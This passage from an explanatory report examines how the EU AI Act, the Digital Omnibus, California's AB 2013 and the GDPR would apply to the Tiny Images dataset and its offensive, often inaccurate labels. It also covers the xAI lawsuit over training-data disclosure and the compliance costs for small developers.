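Article 10 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for the listed sensitive uses on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed that to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). For regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that made the change, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August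 2025. A timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, shows that by then they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

The same regulation makes it easier to check for bias. To find out whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, a developer often needs data on people's ethnicity, which data-protection law treats as sensitive. The original act let developers of high-risk systems use such data under strict conditions. The amended act extends this to companies that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems and models. In January 2026, the EU's data-protection bodies recommended limiting such use to what was strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported, and the final text includes that condition. An outside auditor who neither develops nor uses an AI system would need another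 legal basis.

### Summaries of training data

#### The European template

Companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had to follow a separate set of European rules since 2 August 2025. Enforcement began a year later. Under *Article 53* of the AI Act, they must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of the article's other duties, but not from these two. Providers must use the official template for the summary, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

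The template has sections for large public datasets, scraped websites, and measures to remove illegal content. If a company trained a model partly on Tiny Images, the dataset's name could appear in the company's summary, and someone who knew about the withdrawal could complain. But the template does not require companies to report the share of correct labels or list the labels themselves.

#### California's disclosure law

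Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data on their websites. The law covers systems that produce text, pictures or other content if they were released in 2022 or later and Californians can use them, even for free.

The law, California's *Civil Code section 3111*, lists twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the types of labels, any cleaning, and whether the data contains personal information or copyrighted material. Systems used only for security, flying aircraft in US airspace, or national defence are exempt.

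A developer who had trained a picture generator on Tiny Images could describe the labels as "English nouns from WordNet" and probably satisfy the law. That description would be accurate, but it would leave out the slurs and the 44%.

An earlier draft required "a description of each dataset", according to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup. Legislators replaced this with a "high-level summary", partly because a detailed account could show competitors which data a company uses. The final law does not define "high-level". It also has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

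Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law in December 2025. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) sets out both sides' arguments. xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, is too vague, and amounts to taking its trade secrets without compensation. California replies that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare systems, and that xAI has not named a trade secret it would have to reveal.

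On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. An appeals court heard the company's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. One of its judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law during the case, so the ruling will not settle the main constitutional question. Developers must still publish their summaries in the meantime.

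### Data-protection law and scraped pictures

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to most organisations that handle information about identifiable people. Gebru and colleagues consider it the closest equivalent in machine learning to the laws that protect patients in drug trials. The GDPR covers photographs of recognisable people, even those already on the public web. Many faces in Tiny Images are too small to recognise, but the stored web addresses of the original images and the nouns that are people's names would make at least part of the collection personal data.

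Several of the regulation's rules deal directly with the faults in Tiny Images:

- **Notice.** Anyone who obtains personal data from a third party must normally tell the people concerned. There is an exception for cases where this would take disproportionate effort, particularly in research. Tiny Images would surely have qualified. Spending one minute on each of its roughly 18 million pictures of people would take 300,000 hours, or about 150 years of full-time work.
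- **Accuracy.** Organisations must take reasonable steps to correct or delete false information about people. Many people in Tiny Images had a false label. No other binding rule comes as close to the dataset's 44% accuracy.
- **Sensitive data.** Information that reveals someone's ethnic origin or religion needs a special justification, which research can provide under certain safeguards. To know whether they needed one, the makers would have had to look at which nouns they were attaching to people.
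- **Removal.** People can ask for deletion unless it would seriously impair the research. Deleting one picture out of 79 million would not. The organisation must also tell everyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

The last of these rules would have failed in practice. The makers had no full record of who had downloaded the dataset, and hardly anyone could have asked for removal because nobody had told the people pictured that they were in it.

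The GDPR probably did not bind the makers either. It applies to organisations outside the EU only if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour, and collecting pictures of objects and scenes for research at an American university is hard to fit into either category. The regulation does apply to a European laboratory that still has a copy, and that laboratory is responsible for its copy whatever the makers did.

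California's privacy law would have been less useful, because it covers businesses rather than universities and largely excludes publicly available information. AB 2013 uses the privacy law's definition of personal information, so a developer may be able to state that a set of public web photographs contains no personal information.

### Searching for illegal images

A dataset maker who suspects that a collection contains images of child sexual abuse cannot simply look through it, because possessing such images is a crime in many countries. Comparing the images' hashes with those of known abuse images, as Thiel did for LAION-5B, avoids this problem. This method would probably have worked less well on Tiny Images, because a copy shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels may not produce the same hash as the larger original.

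European law now gives developers a strong reason to clean their data. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems intended to generate such images or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. The regulation's preamble lists data cleaning as the first safeguard.

The preamble also preserves any permissions in national law for certain people to handle illegal images for legitimate purposes, including testing whether an AI system complies with the ban. The passage does not mention searching a training set. The Parliament and Council thus recommend cleaning the data without making clear who may lawfully do it, so developers have to rely on national law. Thiel's approach is still the safest.

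### The rules applied to Tiny Images

The table shows how each rule would apply if someone released Tiny Images today.

| Rule | Covers a free academic dataset? | Forces a look at the nouns? | Shows the 44%? | Reaches the people pictured? | Governs the copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | If the makers write one | Prompts it | Yes | No | No |
| Audit card | If an outsider writes one | Yes, if the audit covers labels | Only if the auditor checks labels | No | No |
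| Ethics review | Sometimes | Unlikely | No | Possibly | No |
| Conference and repository rules | Yes | No | No | No | Only in published research or on the host's site |
| AI Act, Article 10 (from December 2027) | No, only high-risk systems trained on it | Probably | To the developer, not the public | No | Only in high-risk systems |
| AI Act, Article 53 | No, only general-purpose models | No | No | No | May name the dataset |
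| California's AB 2013 | No, only generative systems | No | No | No | May name the source |
| GDPR | Only if European law reaches the makers | Indirectly | No | Yes, on request | Copies held in Europe |

No binding rule would have required the makers of Tiny Images to read the list of nouns before putting the dataset online. AI laws apply when someone builds a system or model, which could have happened years after the dataset's release.

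### What the rules cost, and who gets the blame

Small groups have fewer people to do the paperwork, so a rule that a large company can easily follow could stop a university project. AB 2013 has no exemption for small developers, so a student who released a picture generator would have to cover the same twelve topics as OpenAI. The EU's Digital Omnibus, by contrast, lets smaller companies document high-risk systems on a simplified form.

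For Tiny Images, however, the most useful checks needed little time compared with the eight months of downloading. Reading the nouns would have taken about 42 hours. The makers did check 3,526 labels by hand, which is about five hours' work at five seconds each. Getting consent would have been the hard part, even with simpler paperwork. Requiring it from everyone pictured would have ruled out a collection of this kind. Some critics would welcome that result, but the choice is about which datasets should exist, not how much paperwork to require.

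*Benchmark Data Repositories* suggests moving some of the work to the sites that host datasets. These sites could require a datasheet, carry out basic ethical checks before publication, and name a person who will answer questions. This would help small groups most, since they could follow a standard procedure instead of inventing their own.

Another objection is that makers who release their data are more likely to be blamed for its flaws, since outsiders could audit Tiny Images but not Google's closed JFT-300M. A maker who writes an honest datasheet also gives critics evidence. If rules apply mainly to open datasets, makers have a reason to keep their data secret.

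Disclosure laws partly address this because they apply to companies that keep their datasets closed. *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, by a legal fellow at the Knight Institute, argues that the companies building these systems should not also decide what the public learns about them. The institute supports California in the xAI case. So far, though, the summaries reveal little. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources, such as public material, data from partners and information from users, which would not let an auditor find a slur among the labels.

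A regulator could go further by inspecting the data without making it public. The Digital Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office powers over AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The office's officials can enter a company's premises, examine and copy its data, and appoint independent auditors. The office must publish its decisions on violations. But the officials check for compliance with the AI Act, which has no general rule against slurs in training labels.
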